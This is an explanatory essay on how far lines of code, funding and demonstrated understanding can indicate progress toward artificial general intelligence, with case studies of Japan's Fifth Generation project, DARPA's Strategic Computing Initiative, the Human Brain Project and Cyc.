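# Judging how close a project is to artificial general intelligence: code, funding and understanding as evidence

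## Three indicators of progress and what each can show

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches people across the wide range of mental tasks they can do. Building one was among the first aims of AI research in the 1950s, and whether anyone has done so depends on the definition used. Builders, funders and outside observers have since had to judge how close a given project was. They have mostly relied on how much of the planned system exists as working code, how much money and labour supports it, and how well its builders can show that they understand intelligence.

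Code, funding and understanding can give conflicting evidence of how close a project is to artificial general intelligence. Imagine a funder with enough money for only one of three applicants. The first team has written several hundred thousand lines of code, and most of the parts in its design run. The second has written little code but has a budget that would pay a hundred engineers for years. The third is a handful of people with a theory of intelligence, a few theorems and almost no software. None of them has a machine with anything like general ability that the funder could test, so the funder has to rely on indicators. An indicator is something observable now that people take as evidence of how near a project is to its goal, and each applicant offers a different one.

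### What "AGI" means and where the term came from

People aimed to build artificial general intelligence before it had that name. Mark Gubrud used the term in a 1997 paper for systems that equal or exceed the human brain in speed and complexity and could replace a person in almost any operation that requires intelligence. Shane Legg, later a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, came up with the same term in 2001 without knowing of Gubrud's paper, and Ben Goertzel, who went on to lead the OpenCog project, used it as the title of a book. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), which Legg co-wrote, gives this history.

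In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell recalls that the term "artificial general intelligence" caught on because some researchers thought their field had shrunk to single tasks such as chess. Joanna Bryson, who worked in AI at the time, tells the magazine that the term was also a put-down, used to separate colleagues seen as doing meaningful work from those seen as wasting their time. Some of the "narrow" work later helped the whole field.

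Definitions of AGI have since multiplied. The definition in Goertzel's book requires a reasonable degree of self-understanding and the ability to learn to solve problems that are new to the system. OpenAI's charter requires autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, and other researchers define AGI by performance on a test. Jasmine Sun's *agi (disambiguation)* (2025) follows this shift towards measurable definitions as far as a reported clause in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, under which AGI arrives when OpenAI has systems that can make $100 billion in profits. That definition makes money the goal, so it is no use for judging whether money is good evidence of progress.

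### The three indicators

Implementation is the code that exists. People measure it in lines of code or in implementation milestones. A milestone is a named part of the planned system, such as a memory module, that the team has built and that runs. It counts as reached even if the whole system can't do anything new as a result.

Funding covers money and the labour it buys. It is an input measure, which counts what goes into a project, such as staff, hours or computing, rather than what comes out.

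Demonstrated understanding is evidence that the builders know why their method should work. A theorem, a prediction that later came true, or an explanation that somebody has checked would count, but a confident essay would not. The builders' understanding is a separate matter from whether a machine understands anything.

This list deliberately excludes what a system can do, because that is what the indicators are supposed to predict. Burnell and colleagues make a similar distinction when they define progress by what a system accomplishes, not how it does so. The separation matters because if a running memory module counted as progress towards AGI by definition, implementation could never turn out to be a bad indicator.

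### Counting lines of code

Deciding which lines of a program to count is harder than counting them, which software can do in seconds. The USC Center for Software Engineering's *COCOMO II Model Definition Manual* (2000), written for people who estimate software costs, has a checklist of several pages for this decision. It counts logical statements, so a statement spread over three lines of the screen counts once. The checklist excludes comments, blank lines, commercial libraries, code produced by a generator program and anything the programmers removed. It includes code copied unchanged from an earlier version and duplicates stored within the program, so a routine pasted in ten places counts ten times, even where one shared copy would do.

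The line count also depends on the programming language. The manual lists how many lines various languages need per function point, a measure of what software does for its users, calculated from its inputs, outputs, queries and files. C needs 128 lines, C++ 55, Lisp (for decades a favourite language of AI researchers) 64 and basic assembly language 320. By those averages, a program that takes 100,000 lines in C would take 50,000 in Lisp and 250,000 in assembly. The ratios are rough at best for AI work, because function points suit a payroll system, which mostly handles inputs and outputs, better than a program that does most of its work internally.

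Copying and deleting code also make a program's size a less reliable measure of the work behind it. To estimate the effort behind copied code, an estimator has to convert it into an equivalent number of new lines. The conversion rate varies enormously. A component that programmers reuse untouched may take about 5% of the effort of a new one, while one that they have to modify heavily can, at worst, take twice the effort of starting afresh. Deleted code also took work, but it doesn't appear in the finished program. In the manual's example, a project delivers 100,000 lines after throwing away another 20,000, and the estimator should treat it as 120,000 lines of work. In research, abandoning a bad idea may be the most useful thing a team does all year, but the raw line count leaves out that work or even makes it look like a step backwards.

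The Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra thought the practice was wrong at the root. In *On the cruelty of really teaching computing science* (1988) he complained that managers who measure programmers by lines per month encourage insipid code, and then went further: anyone who insists on counting lines should book them as "lines spent", where the conventional wisdom had them as "lines produced". If two programs do the same job, the shorter one is normally easier to check and to change, so length belongs with the costs. (Dijkstra was not thinking of AGI projects. In the same talk he called the effort to mimic the human mind "rather silly".)

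Applied to AGI, his objection means that a very large program is ambiguous. Its builders may have implemented much of what intelligence needs, or they may have written extra code because they failed to find a shorter way. We can't determine which from the count alone, but it does show that somebody did a lot of work, and there is a formula for how much.

### From lines to labour

Barry Boehm, an American software engineer, published the Constructive Cost Model, or COCOMO, in 1981. Its basic version for small teams doing familiar kinds of work is:

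effort in person-months = 2.4 × (thousands of lines)^1.05

For a program of 100,000 lines, the formula gives 2.4 × 100^1.05, or about 302 person-months, which is one person working for about 25 years. Because the exponent is slightly above 1, effort grows a little faster than size, and a program twice as long takes about 2.07 times the labour. A companion formula for calendar time, 2.5 × (person-months)^0.38, gives about 22 months, which implies a team of about 14.

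These figures are less exact than they look. *A decision support system for planning, control and auditing of DOD software* (Sullivan and Darabond, 1986) reports that Boehm calibrated the model on 63 projects that the defence contractor TRW finished between 1964 and 1979, and that even for those projects the basic version came within a factor of two of the true effort only 60% of the time. The small-team formula is also meant for programs of up to about 50,000 lines that need little innovation, so an AGI project of 100,000 lines is a poor fit in both size and need for innovation. Boehm's formula for software that needs much innovation under tight constraints, 3.6 × (thousands of lines)^1.20, gives about 904 person-months for the same 100,000 lines, three times the small-team estimate. The USC Center for Software Engineering, using a later model calibrated on 161 projects, estimates 587 person-months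 for an average large project of that size.

Still, every version of the model converts lines of code into labour, which can be multiplied by pay rates to estimate a cost. Wheeler (2004), in *The Linux Kernel*, did this for the core of the Linux operating system, which then had about 4.29 million lines. The basic formula, with a salary of $56,286 a year and a factor of 2.4 for overheads, gave a redevelopment cost of $176 million. Wheeler then used a fuller version of the model that allows for the difficulty of operating systems, and the estimate rose to $612 million. At the same salary and overhead factor, the 302 person-months above would cost about $3.4 million.

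Wheeler cautions that a program nobody wants has no value, however much it cost to make. This caution matters more for research than for Linux. He also points out that Linux developers often build several competing solutions and keep the best one, so the surviving code reflects only part of their work.

A funder who sees both a large program and a large budget does not have two independent pieces of evidence, because lines of code are roughly a record of labour that somebody has already paid for or volunteered. The overlap is loose, though, since a budget may go on computing rather than programmers, and estimates for the same program can differ by a factor of three.

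### When an indicator is informative

A sign is informative to the extent that it is more common among projects that succeed than among projects that fail. The funder therefore needs to know how common it is in both groups. An office, for example, is no evidence either way, because nearly all projects have one, whether they succeed or fail.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 5% of AGI projects of a certain kind will succeed, and that 80% of the successes and 60% of the failures have a large code base when a funder looks at them. Out of 1,000 projects, 50 will succeed, 40 of them with a large code base, and 950 will fail, 570 of them with one. So 610 projects have a large code base, and 40 of those will succeed. Seeing a large code base therefore raises the funder's estimate of a project's chance of success from 5% to about 6.6%.

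The odds of success after seeing the sign equal the odds before, multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the sign's frequency among successes divided by its frequency among failures. Here the odds start at 1 to 19 and the ratio is 80/60, or 4/3. If only 8% of failures had a large code base, instead of 60%, and the figure for successes stayed at 80%, the ratio would be 10 and the same observation would raise the chance of success to about 34%.

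In the invented example, the absence of a large code base is somewhat more informative to the funder than its presence. Of the projects without one, 10 succeed and 380 fail, so its absence roughly halves the chance of success, to 2.6%. If a large budget had the same frequencies as a large code base and were independent of it within each group, seeing both would raise the chance to about 8.6%. But if the budget only paid for the code, it adds no further evidence and the chance stays at 6.6%.

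The real ratios for money and code are probably on the low side, because outsiders rarely assess a project until it has raised funds and written some code, so the failures anyone hears of have usually done both. Demonstrated understanding could in principle have a higher ratio, since a wrong theory rarely produces a confirmed prediction. But a correct theorem may have little to do with any machine that people can build, and failed projects can have theorems too.

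### The missing comparison group

Replacing the invented percentages with real ones would require a list of AGI projects that succeeded and failed, with the state of each at some earlier date. The closest thing to a register of projects is a pair of surveys from the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank. The first found 45 active projects in 2017. *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) found 72, spread over 37 countries. Most of that growth came from a more thorough search. Using new methods, the second survey identified 70 projects that had been active in 2017, of which 57 were still active in 2020.

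There have been many attempts to build AGI, and 13 of the 70 projects went quiet within three years. That figure is imprecise, because a project counted as "active" if it had any visible update in the preceding three years, such as a blog post, even without signs of technical progress. The count also excluded deep-learning groups that did not say they were trying to build AGI, and many projects that stated the aim but showed little other activity were listed separately.

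Nobody can list the projects that have succeeded in building AGI, because people disagree about what counts. Scientific American notes that some prominent computer scientists think language models already qualify, while the psychologist Alison Gopnik tells the magazine that general intelligence does not exist in machines or in people. Sun expects that when a company does announce AGI, people will argue about whether it counts. Fitzgerald and colleagues use a fairly undemanding definition, AI that can reason across a wide range of domains, and accept that such a system might not be very sophisticated. If today's language models do count, the successes come from a few companies using similar methods in the same years, which is closer to one case than to a sample.

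The 2020 survey is more useful on project size. Its bands run from about five or fewer full-time staff to 50 or more. Most projects were small to medium, and the largest was over 100 times the size of the smallest. Fitzgerald and colleagues used size as a proxy for each project's capacity to build AGI, but warn that it may be "imperfect or even misleading". Talent, funding and computing power often go unreported, and experts disagree about which technical approaches could work. About half the projects published no code, so an outsider could not have counted their lines of code either. A funder judging by headcount in 2020 would have put the four largest projects in the same band, although OpenAI and DeepMind were companies developing AI, while Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project were academic projects to model the brain.

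## Three government programmes with large budgets

The Human Brain Project, which the European Union ran from 2013 to 2023, was one of the four largest entries in the 2020 survey. It had two well-known predecessors. Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry started the Fifth Generation Computer Systems project in 1982. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which pays for high-risk military research, responded with the Strategic Computing Initiative in 1983.

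None of the three programmes used the term AGI. The Japanese wanted computers that reason with stored knowledge, DARPA wanted "machine intelligence" for military use, and the Europeans wanted a simulated human brain. But all three had budgets in the hundreds of millions and long lists of things to build, so a funder judging by money or implementation milestones would have ranked each near the top of the field at the time.

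### Japan's Fifth Generation project

The Japanese plan relied on logic. *Overview of The Fifth Generation Computer Systems Project*, from ICOT, the institute that ran the work, describes logical inference over stored knowledge as the core function of future computing. In logic programming, a programmer writes down facts and rules instead of step-by-step instructions. Given the facts that Aiko is Ken's mother and Ken is Yumi's father, and the rule that a parent's parent is a grandparent, the machine can work out that Aiko is Yumi's grandparent. Each use of a rule counts as one logical inference, so engineers could measure a machine's speed in inferences per second and set a target for it.

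In three stages, they built machines that drew inferences one at a time, then machines that drew many at once, and finally software and trial applications for the parallel machines. By 1992 they had a parallel logic language called KL1, an operating system called PIMOS, and several inference machines with about 1,000 processors in total. The *FGCS Project Evaluation Report*, written at the end of the project, says one such machine ran at about 100 million inferences a second. The evaluator judged that this more than met the original target, but cautioned that "inference" might no longer mean quite what it had meant when the planners set the target.

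Ishikawa (1993), in *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project*, puts the investment at ¥54.15 billion, or $416.54 million, and the workforce at around 100 young engineers. The planners had not fixed the total in advance. They planned each stage at the end of the previous one, and ICOT says the budget was to depend on what the researchers had achieved.

The organisers wanted this speed for a larger purpose. The plans they presented in Tokyo in 1981 included a translation system with a vocabulary of 100,000 words and 90% accuracy, along with machines that could answer questions and understand speech. In its closing account, ICOT claims some success in reasoning, including a legal reasoning system and a program that helps to write other programs. But it still lists natural language among the fields to which researchers would apply the technology in the near future.

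Fast inference was never likely to be enough for understanding language. In the sentence "The milk in the jug is no use because it is sour", "it" refers to the milk, but if the last word were "cracked", "it" would refer to the jug. A machine doing 100 million inferences a second can work out which is meant only if somebody has given it rules about milk and jugs, and understanding ordinary conversation takes an enormous number of such rules. The American project Cyc, begun partly in answer to the Japanese, set out to write them by hand.

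The final evaluations were still favourable. In the *FGCS Project Evaluation Report*, the evaluator who confirmed the speed also ranked the work as equal to the best in the world. In *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project* (1992), Wolfgang Bibel, a specialist in automated reasoning, praised the project for showing that logic could serve as a single framework for designing both machines and software, and for the enormous gains from parallelism. His praise shows that the team carried out its chosen approach well, but not that the approach led to machines that could converse or translate. The inference machines did not sell either.

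### How Washington read the Japanese budget

American politicians took the Japanese programme as a sign that Japan was about to lead in computing. *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002) traces much of the alarm to *The Fifth Generation*, a 1983 book by the AI researcher Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck, which argued that Japan was about to dominate another American invention. Feigenbaum gave a House of Representatives committee the same warning. Anthony Battista, a leading staff member of the House Armed Services Committee, told DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, that Japan would do to computers what it had done to cars. Cooper was asking for $50 million to start his own programme, and Battista advised him to spend substantially more.

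Cooper had visited Japan, as had Robert Kahn, the head of DARPA's computing office, who had conceived the American programme. Both came back thinking that the Japanese were far behind and on the wrong path. Cooper still used the Japanese threat as an argument, and he later told Roland and Shiman that he had done so "unabashedly" in private talks with members of Congress. President Reagan signed the programme into law in December 1983.

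DARPA went on to spend about $1 billion, some 2.4 times Ishikawa's figure for the Japanese project. American companies funded a research consortium called MCC, which had 21 members and a budget approaching $70 million by 1985, and Britain started its own Alvey Programme. These later programmes were largely reactions to the Japanese one, so an observer in 1984 should have counted all of them together as closer to one piece of evidence than three or four. The observer could easily have thought that several groups of experts had independently concluded that intelligent machines were near.

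### A billion dollars for machine intelligence

DARPA planned to develop chips, computer designs and AI software together to build machines that could see, hear, speak and reason. Kahn drew the plan as a pyramid with machine intelligence at the top, and expected advances in the lower layers to lead to advances in the higher ones. Cooper wanted products he could explain to generals and Congress, so the October 1983 plan also promised a robot vehicle for the army, a "pilot's associate" to help air force pilots, and battle-planning software for the navy, each with a timeline to 1993.

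The plan set precise targets for the vehicle, which was to travel 50 kilometres across country at up to 60 km/h, scout a target and report back. DARPA estimated that this would take an expert system (a program that applies rules taken from human specialists) with about 6,500 rules and 7,000 rule firings a second. Expert systems at the time had about 2,000 rules and managed 50 to 100 firings a second. The vehicle's vision would need 10 to 100 billion instructions a second, at least 250 times what ordinary machines could do. An earlier draft of the plan said that success would depend on "technological breakthroughs". Roland and Shiman point out that nobody can schedule breakthroughs, yet the vehicle's managers had to start designing it before any had arrived.

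Frederick Brooks, who had led the software work for IBM's System/360 computers, and Robert Everett, a veteran of early air-defence computing, doubted that AI was as mature as DARPA claimed. Both sat on a panel that reviewed the military uses of the programme. Brooks feared the programme would waste "a generation of our brightest young scientists" on problems that were not ready. Their dissent appeared in a broadly favourable report in December 1984, a year after Congress had approved the money.

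The plan had asked for about $600 million in a first phase. DARPA records that Roland obtained through a freedom-of-information request add up to $1,000,417,775.68 over eleven financial years. (The total runs to the cent, although the records don't make clear whether DARPA had spent all of the money or only committed it.)

### The road tests of the Autonomous Land Vehicle

The army's robot, the Autonomous Land Vehicle, was the showpiece of the programme. Martin Marietta, an aerospace company, built it on an eight-wheeled chassis with a video camera at the front. The software looked for the edges of the road in the camera image, calculated a line down the middle and steered along it. At the first demonstration, in May 1985, the vehicle had to follow a fairly straight paved road for a kilometre, and the rules let it drive without using its vision for up to a quarter of the way. It covered 1,016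 metres in 1,060 seconds, a slow walking pace, and used its vision for 870 of those metres.

The vehicle also passed later, harder tests. In November 1985 it took a sharp curve, stopped at a junction, turned round and drove back. In the summer of 1987 it crossed open country on a route its own software had chosen, which Roland and Shiman record as a first for any autonomous vehicle. That November it reached the required 20 km/h, averaged 14 km/h against a target of 10, and steered round plastic dustbins in the road.

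The software behind these results was fragile. Mud on the road, tree shadows and glittering pebbles in the tarmac disrupted it, and performance could change from one test to the next. The first road-following method worked in the laboratory but failed on a real road. The second assumed that the ground was flat. The third handled hills but not curves, and the fourth handled both but ran too slowly for the computers on board. One contractor couldn't try out its obstacle-avoidance program in a car park because it worked only on roads. By late 1985 the vehicle was running 25,000 to 30,000 lines of code on ten processors. Observers blamed its erratic behaviour on that complexity, which anyone judging the project by lines of code would have counted as progress.

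Martin Marietta's engineers had little choice but to use whatever would pass the next test. They ran over 400 tests in the two months before the June 1986 demonstration, and a public failure could have damaged the whole programme. University researchers who were meant to use the vehicle for riskier experiments struggled to get time on it. A review panel visited the site near Denver the day after the successful demonstration of November 1987. One member, Takeo Kanade of Carnegie Mellon University, praised the engineers but complained that much of their effort went into finding existing techniques they could put together for a show. The army had shown little interest in the vehicle, and DARPA dropped the remaining milestones and cancelled it in April 1988.

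The vehicle met its targets, but this did not bring a general ability to see and plan much closer. Each test defined a road, a speed and a set of obstacles, and the engineers could prepare for exactly those. The tests were still real achievements, and the National Academies' *Historical Perspective* calls the vehicle the next major advance in outdoor autonomous mobility. Some of the more lasting progress came from a smaller project alongside it. Carnegie Mellon built its own test van, Navlab, with programme money and kept improving the design after the cancellation. A successor drove at up to 62 miles per hour on the highway using neural networks, a method that the Strategic Computing planners had discounted.

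### What the American programme achieved

The rest of the programme had mixed results. Expert systems and computer vision had looked the most promising in 1983 but disappointed most. Roland and Shiman judge that speech recognition and natural language met or exceeded their goals. The navy got two useful planning systems. DART, a later addition that planned the loading of military transport, reportedly helped the US so much in the 1991 Gulf War that it repaid everything DARPA had spent on AI in the programme, though that is hard to check. No part of the programme produced the general machine intelligence at the top of Kahn's pyramid, and by the end of the 1980s DARPA had quietly shifted the effort to high-performance computing, which meant very fast numerical calculation.

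Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office (GAO), reviewed that successor programme near the end of the ten years. According to GAO's *High Performance Computing* (1993), DARPA had largely proved that massively parallel computing, which splits a calculation among hundreds or thousands of processors, was feasible, but the software was still too primitive to make the machines useful. Congress had not asked GAO what had become of machine intelligence. Roland and Shiman think it should have, and they call for a formal review whenever the government pays for a project on this scale.

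They judge the plan harshly but are kinder about the spending. They describe the initiative as a pot of money that supported the underlying technology, and think DARPA probably spent it at least as effectively as other government research programmes spent theirs. DARPA commissioned their history but withdrew its support before they finished, so they had some reason to be irritated. But they give credit freely, which makes their mixed verdict easy to believe.

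### The Human Brain Project

Henry Markram, a neuroscientist in Lausanne, made the best-known forecast about the Human Brain Project before the project existed. In July 2009 he told a TED conference in Oxford that his team could build a human brain within ten years. His Blue Brain Project had by then simulated a small column of rat cortex with about 10,000 neurons, while a human brain has about 86 billion.

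In 2013 the European Commission chose Markram's proposal as one of two winners in a research competition. Each winner could expect about €1 billion over ten years from the EU and other partners. The plan, which roughly matched his earlier forecast, was to collect existing knowledge about the brain and use it to rebuild the brain piece by piece in supercomputer models.

Neuroscientists objected publicly less than a year after the project started. In 2014 its leaders cut a division for cognitive neuroscience, the study of how brain activity produces thought and behaviour, from the core of the next phase. That July more than 150 researchers sent the Commission an open letter, and the number of signatories later rose to about 800. They called the project too narrow, warned that it might well fail to reach its goals, and threatened to boycott it unless an independent review led to changes. Project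 leaders replied that they were building computing tools and that other grants already paid for much of European neuroscience. Some signatories had funding at stake, but many people who knew the subject still thought the plan was unsound.

A mediator, Wolfgang Marquardt, who headed the Jülich research centre in Germany, largely agreed with them. In March 2015 he reported that both the project's leaders and the Commission had raised unrealistic expectations about simulating the whole brain, which had damaged the project's scientific credibility. His committee recommended new management, bringing back cognitive neuroscience, and focusing on tools that other researchers could use. The project dissolved the three-man executive committee that Markram had led. Later that year his Lausanne group and its partners published a detailed reconstruction of about 31,000 neurons in a tiny piece of rat cortex.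 This was serious work, but a human brain has nearly three million times as many neurons.

The ten years in Markram's forecast ran out in 2019, and the project ended in September 2023 without a simulated human brain. It cost about €607 million, including €406 million from the EU. Its results were closer to what the mediator had recommended than to what Markram had promised. Researchers made a three-dimensional atlas of the brain from thin slices of donated brains and built EBRAINS, a shared platform with data and modelling tools. Engineers in Manchester built a brain-inspired computer with a million processor cores. A group in Marseille developed models of individual epilepsy patients' brains, which doctors have been testing as a guide to surgery.

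The atlas and the platform are useful to neuroscientists even if no one simulates a whole brain, but they are weaker evidence about the forecast. An atlas shows where brain regions are, and a detailed model can reproduce electrical activity that researchers have already measured, but neither shows that the builders know how that activity produces thought. This was part of the objection to cutting cognitive neuroscience.

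### Funding as a cause and funding as evidence

People who point to a large budget as a good sign may mean that money makes progress more likely, because it pays for staff, equipment and failed attempts. Or they may mean that the funders must have seen evidence that success was near. The first claim can be true without the second. If a government picked a field by lottery, its money would still help the researchers, but its choice would not be evidence about the field's prospects.

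The programmes support the first claim fairly well. Before DARPA's backing, few manufacturers sold massively parallel computers, and GAO judged its support critical to the development of several. DARPA also paid for a service that made chips to university researchers' own designs, so that they could test ideas they otherwise could not have built. In Japan, the *FGCS Project Evaluation Report* has a section on research training, and several of the people trained worked for Japanese companies. Such training and shared equipment can outlast the project that paid for them, though lists of milestones rarely include them.

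It is harder to say how much would have happened anyway. Brooks told DARPA in 1984 that powerful microcomputers would serve the military better, and he thought the market was already developing them without help. Roland and Shiman regard microcomputers as an important line of development that Strategic Computing neither anticipated nor led. Money also achieves less when a necessary idea is missing. Roland and Shiman contrast the programme with the Apollo moon landings, where engineers had the components or could soon develop them, and could fix a lagging part by spending more on it, whereas Kahn and Cooper needed parts that nobody had invented. *ARPA and SCI*, a review of Roland and Shiman's book, suggests that many of the goals may have been premature.

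The second claim depends on how funders decide. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fifth of ambitious research fields are ready for a breakthrough, and that a government funds 60% of those. If it also funds half of the unready fields, perhaps because a rival country is doing so, then news that it has funded a field should raise an outsider's estimate that the field is ready from 20% to only about 23%. If it funds just a tenth of the unready fields, the same news should raise the estimate to 60%. The difference comes from how often the government rejects unready fields, and the size of the budget doesn't enter into the calculation.

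Strategic Computing looks like the first kind of case. Congress approved the money partly out of fear of a Japanese lead that Cooper did not believe in, and the strongest technical doubts were published a year too late to matter. When asked at a 1985 conference whether the programme was succeeding, one participant replied that it was "already a success. We've got the money." The Human Brain Project did have to win a competition, which should count as some evidence in its favour. But the Commission was choosing among proposals before there were results to check, and the protest that followed gave an outsider better evidence about the chances of a simulated brain than the €1 billion had.

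The Japanese ministry's funding arrangement was the most informative, at least on paper, because it tied the budget to results as the work progressed. Continued funding was therefore some evidence that the researchers were achieving what the ministry had asked for. An outsider would also have had to know what counted as an achievement to use the funding as evidence about machine intelligence, and the clearest measure was the number of inferences per second.

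## Cyc: counting hand-written knowledge

Douglas Lenat, an American computer scientist, spent almost forty years trying to give computers common sense. He began the Cyc project (from "encyclopedia") in 1984 at MCC, an American research consortium, which spun it off as a company, Cycorp, in 1995. Cyc consists of a knowledge base of common-sense statements, which staff write by hand in formal logic, and an inference engine, a program that draws conclusions from them. Lenat wanted a system with human-level breadth and depth of knowledge, which was his version of AGI.

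He also estimated how much knowledge it would take. Few people trying to build AGI have committed to a number, so Cyc is a rare chance to compare an estimate with what happened.

### One fact and one inference

Cyc's staff call each statement an assertion and write it in a language called CycL. The assertion that dogs are mammals looks like this:

`(#$genls #$Dog #$Mammal)`

The word `genls` means that everything in the first group also belongs to the second. If someone adds `(#$isa #$Rex #$Dog)`, which means that Rex is a dog, the inference engine can conclude `(#$isa #$Rex #$Mammal)`. Nobody has to enter separately that Rex is a mammal, or that what is generally true of mammals is true of Rex.

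Most common-sense rules have exceptions. Cyc can treat "birds fly" as true by default and drop the conclusion when told that a particular bird is a penguin. It also has to handle statements that contradict each other. *Birth of a Thinking Machine* (Hiltzik, 2001), a report for the Los Angeles Times, gives the example that Dracula is a vampire and that vampires do not exist. Cyc can hold both because each assertion belongs to a context, the first to fiction and the second to the physical world.

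Lenat's team went through encyclopedia articles sentence by sentence and wrote down what the author had assumed readers already knew. *On the Thresholds of Knowledge* (Lenat and Feigenbaum, 1987) gives the example of an article on smelting. If people use up coke to turn ore into metal, then coke and ore must both be worth less than the metal. Encyclopedias leave this out. The staff would add it and then generalise it to say that the products of commercial processes are worth more than their inputs.

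### Why the number of assertions mattered

Lenat's earlier programs had stopped producing new ideas. AM, which he wrote in the 1970s, started with 78 mathematical concepts and 243 rules of thumb, and searched for new concepts that looked interesting. It found division by looking for the inverse of multiplication. Eventually it returned to elementary arithmetic and stopped, after a warning that nothing left on its list had a high enough priority. Its successor, Eurisko, could also invent new rules of thumb, and its spaceship designs won a national war-game tournament two years running, but it too stopped producing new ideas. Lenat blamed how little knowledge both programs had started with.

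His co-author was Edward Feigenbaum, whose warnings about Japan had helped win support for Strategic Computing. Feigenbaum had better evidence for the power of knowledge, from Dendral, a chemistry program he had helped build that worked out the structure of a molecule from laboratory measurements. For one formula, C20H43N, geometry alone allowed 42,867,912 structures. Rules about chemical bonds cut that to 14.7 million, and rules about mass spectra and basic chemistry cut it to about 1.07 million. Adding rules for interpreting nuclear magnetic resonance measurements left a single structure, so the program no longer had to search.

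Programs like Dendral worked well in narrow fields and failed absurdly outside them. Lenat and Feigenbaum imagine a program for skin diseases that diagnoses measles in a ten-year-old car with reddish spots. People avoid such mistakes by falling back on general knowledge or drawing analogies with other fields. So Lenat and Feigenbaum proposed to supply general knowledge on a huge scale, which they thought would also solve the problem of learning.

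The learning argument assumes that staff can add knowledge by hand at a roughly constant rate, while a program that reads learns faster the more it already knows, because understanding a sentence takes knowledge. At first, reading adds knowledge far more slowly than writing assertions by hand. Once the system knows enough, the two rates become equal, and beyond that point it learns mainly by reading. After it has read what people know, it has to make discoveries of its own. Lenat compared the hand-written stage to priming a pump.

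If this is right, *K\** − *K* is the distance to the turning point, and anyone can follow progress by counting what is in the knowledge base. An implementation count would then directly measure how close the project was, which nobody could claim for lines of code.

The weak point is how Lenat and Feigenbaum arrived at *K\**. They first estimated that an adult's knowledge would fill about a million frames, each a record of what the system holds about one concept. Thirty thousand encyclopedia articles at 30 frames each gave 900,000. The AI researcher Marvin Minsky's figure of four new memories an hour, over the roughly 200,000 hours from birth to age 21, gave 800,000. A Japanese dictionary project, with 200,000 words in each of a few languages, suggested a similar total.

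They then guessed that a system would need 20–50% of this. They reasoned that a listener might have to know 30% of all the concepts people use as analogies to have a 30% chance of knowing the one a speaker chooses. This assumes that useful analogies are spread evenly over everything people know, an assumption they admitted making for lack of data. The calculation also doesn't involve a program learning to read, so it is very unlikely that the amount of knowledge two people need to converse comfortably is also the amount at which a machine's reading overtakes human typing.

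Lenat and Feigenbaum ranked their claims by how strongly they believed them, and put the three-stage plan and its timetable at the bottom. They said the way to find out whether they were right was to build the system.

### The estimates against the record

The 1987 plan was for a knowledge base of under a million frames, at a cost of $50 million and about 200 person-years of work spread over a decade. Learning from language would take perhaps another decade. (Lenat's first published plan, in 1985, had been more optimistic still, with about 150 person-years to encode 30,000 articles by 1993.)

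Lenat (1995), in *CYC*, reported about 100,000 concepts and a million hand-made assertions after 100 person-years of work. Hiltzik gives figures for 2001. The best source for the end of Lenat's life is a long history of the project that Yuxi Liu published in 2025, after collecting papers, talks and old web pages into an archive. Tsai (2025), in *Obituary for Cyc*, reprints part of Liu's abstract, which gives the final totals.

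| | Estimate in 1987 (Lenat and Feigenbaum) | 1995 (Lenat) | 2001 (Hiltzik) | By Lenat's death in 2023 (Liu, in Tsai) | Final figure ÷ estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | under 1 million frames | 1 million assertions | 1.4 million assertions | about 30 million assertions | about 3, after a rough conversion |
| Labour | about 200 person-years | 100 person-years | 500 person-years | 2,000 person-years | 10 |
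| Cost | $50 million | no figure | $50 million | $200 million | 4 |
| Time from 1984 | about 10 years | 11 years | 17 years | 39 years | about 4 |

Inflation accounts for part of the cost overrun, because a dollar bought more in 1987 than in later decades. It does not affect the labour figure, which is about 13 times the 150 person-years in the 1985 plan.

Comparing Cyc's size with the target of a million frames requires converting frames to assertions, since one frame holds several. In 1995 Cyc had about ten assertions for each concept. At that rate a million frames is about 10 million assertions, and Cyc ended with three times as many. The conversion is crude, but Lenat used a similar figure in 1991, when he hoped to reach the break-even point at about 10 million facts in 1994 or 1995. If a system needs only 20–50% of what an adult knows, the target drops to 2–5 million assertions, and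 Cyc's final total was 6 to 15 times that.

The labour figures also show how much assertions differ from one another. Staff produced about 10,000 assertions per person-year up to 1995, 1,000 between 1995 and 2001 (the totals imply 400 person-years for 400,000 new assertions), and about 19,000 after 2001. Part of this variation must come from bookkeeping, since the totals may not all include the same work, and part comes from assertions becoming easier to write. In the 2000s Cycorp built a database on terrorism for the US government with over 200,000 assertions. Many were plain facts, such as the year a group was founded, and a lightly trained specialist could enter up to 100 assertions an hour. The count gives each of these the same weight as the rule about coke and ore.

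Better writing can also reduce the number of assertions. Suppose Cyc has 10,000 assertions about how biologists classify living things, and somebody wants to add that no mouse is a moose, no moose is a maple, and so on for every pair. That could take around 100 million more assertions, or a single rule that two groups have no members in common unless one is known to contain the other. Cyc can draw the same conclusions either way. Dijkstra's complaint about counting lines of code applies here too, and more strongly, because Lenat wanted his staff to be good at finding general rules.

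### What outsiders could test

Vaughan Pratt, a computer scientist at Stanford, spent two and a half hours with Cyc and a Cyc engineer. Hiltzik dates the visit to 1984, which is almost certainly wrong because the project had only just begun. Pratt's own account is from 1994. Cyc impressed him by finding inconsistencies between databases, but when he asked whether people can run and how big the Earth is, it couldn't find the relevant facts. "Cyc didn't know what it knew," he told the newspaper. Cycorp's programmers later told him they had fixed the fault.

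The test was short and informal, but the failure matters because a fact that the inference engine can't find in time raises the count without adding to what the system can do. Finding facts also tends to get harder as the knowledge base grows, so past some point extra assertions could even slow the system down.

By Cycorp's account, the Pentagon gave it and a dozen other teams 300 pages of difficult material to put into their systems in 1998, then asked complicated questions about strategy. Cycorp says Cyc scored more than all the other systems combined. Hiltzik cites no independent account.

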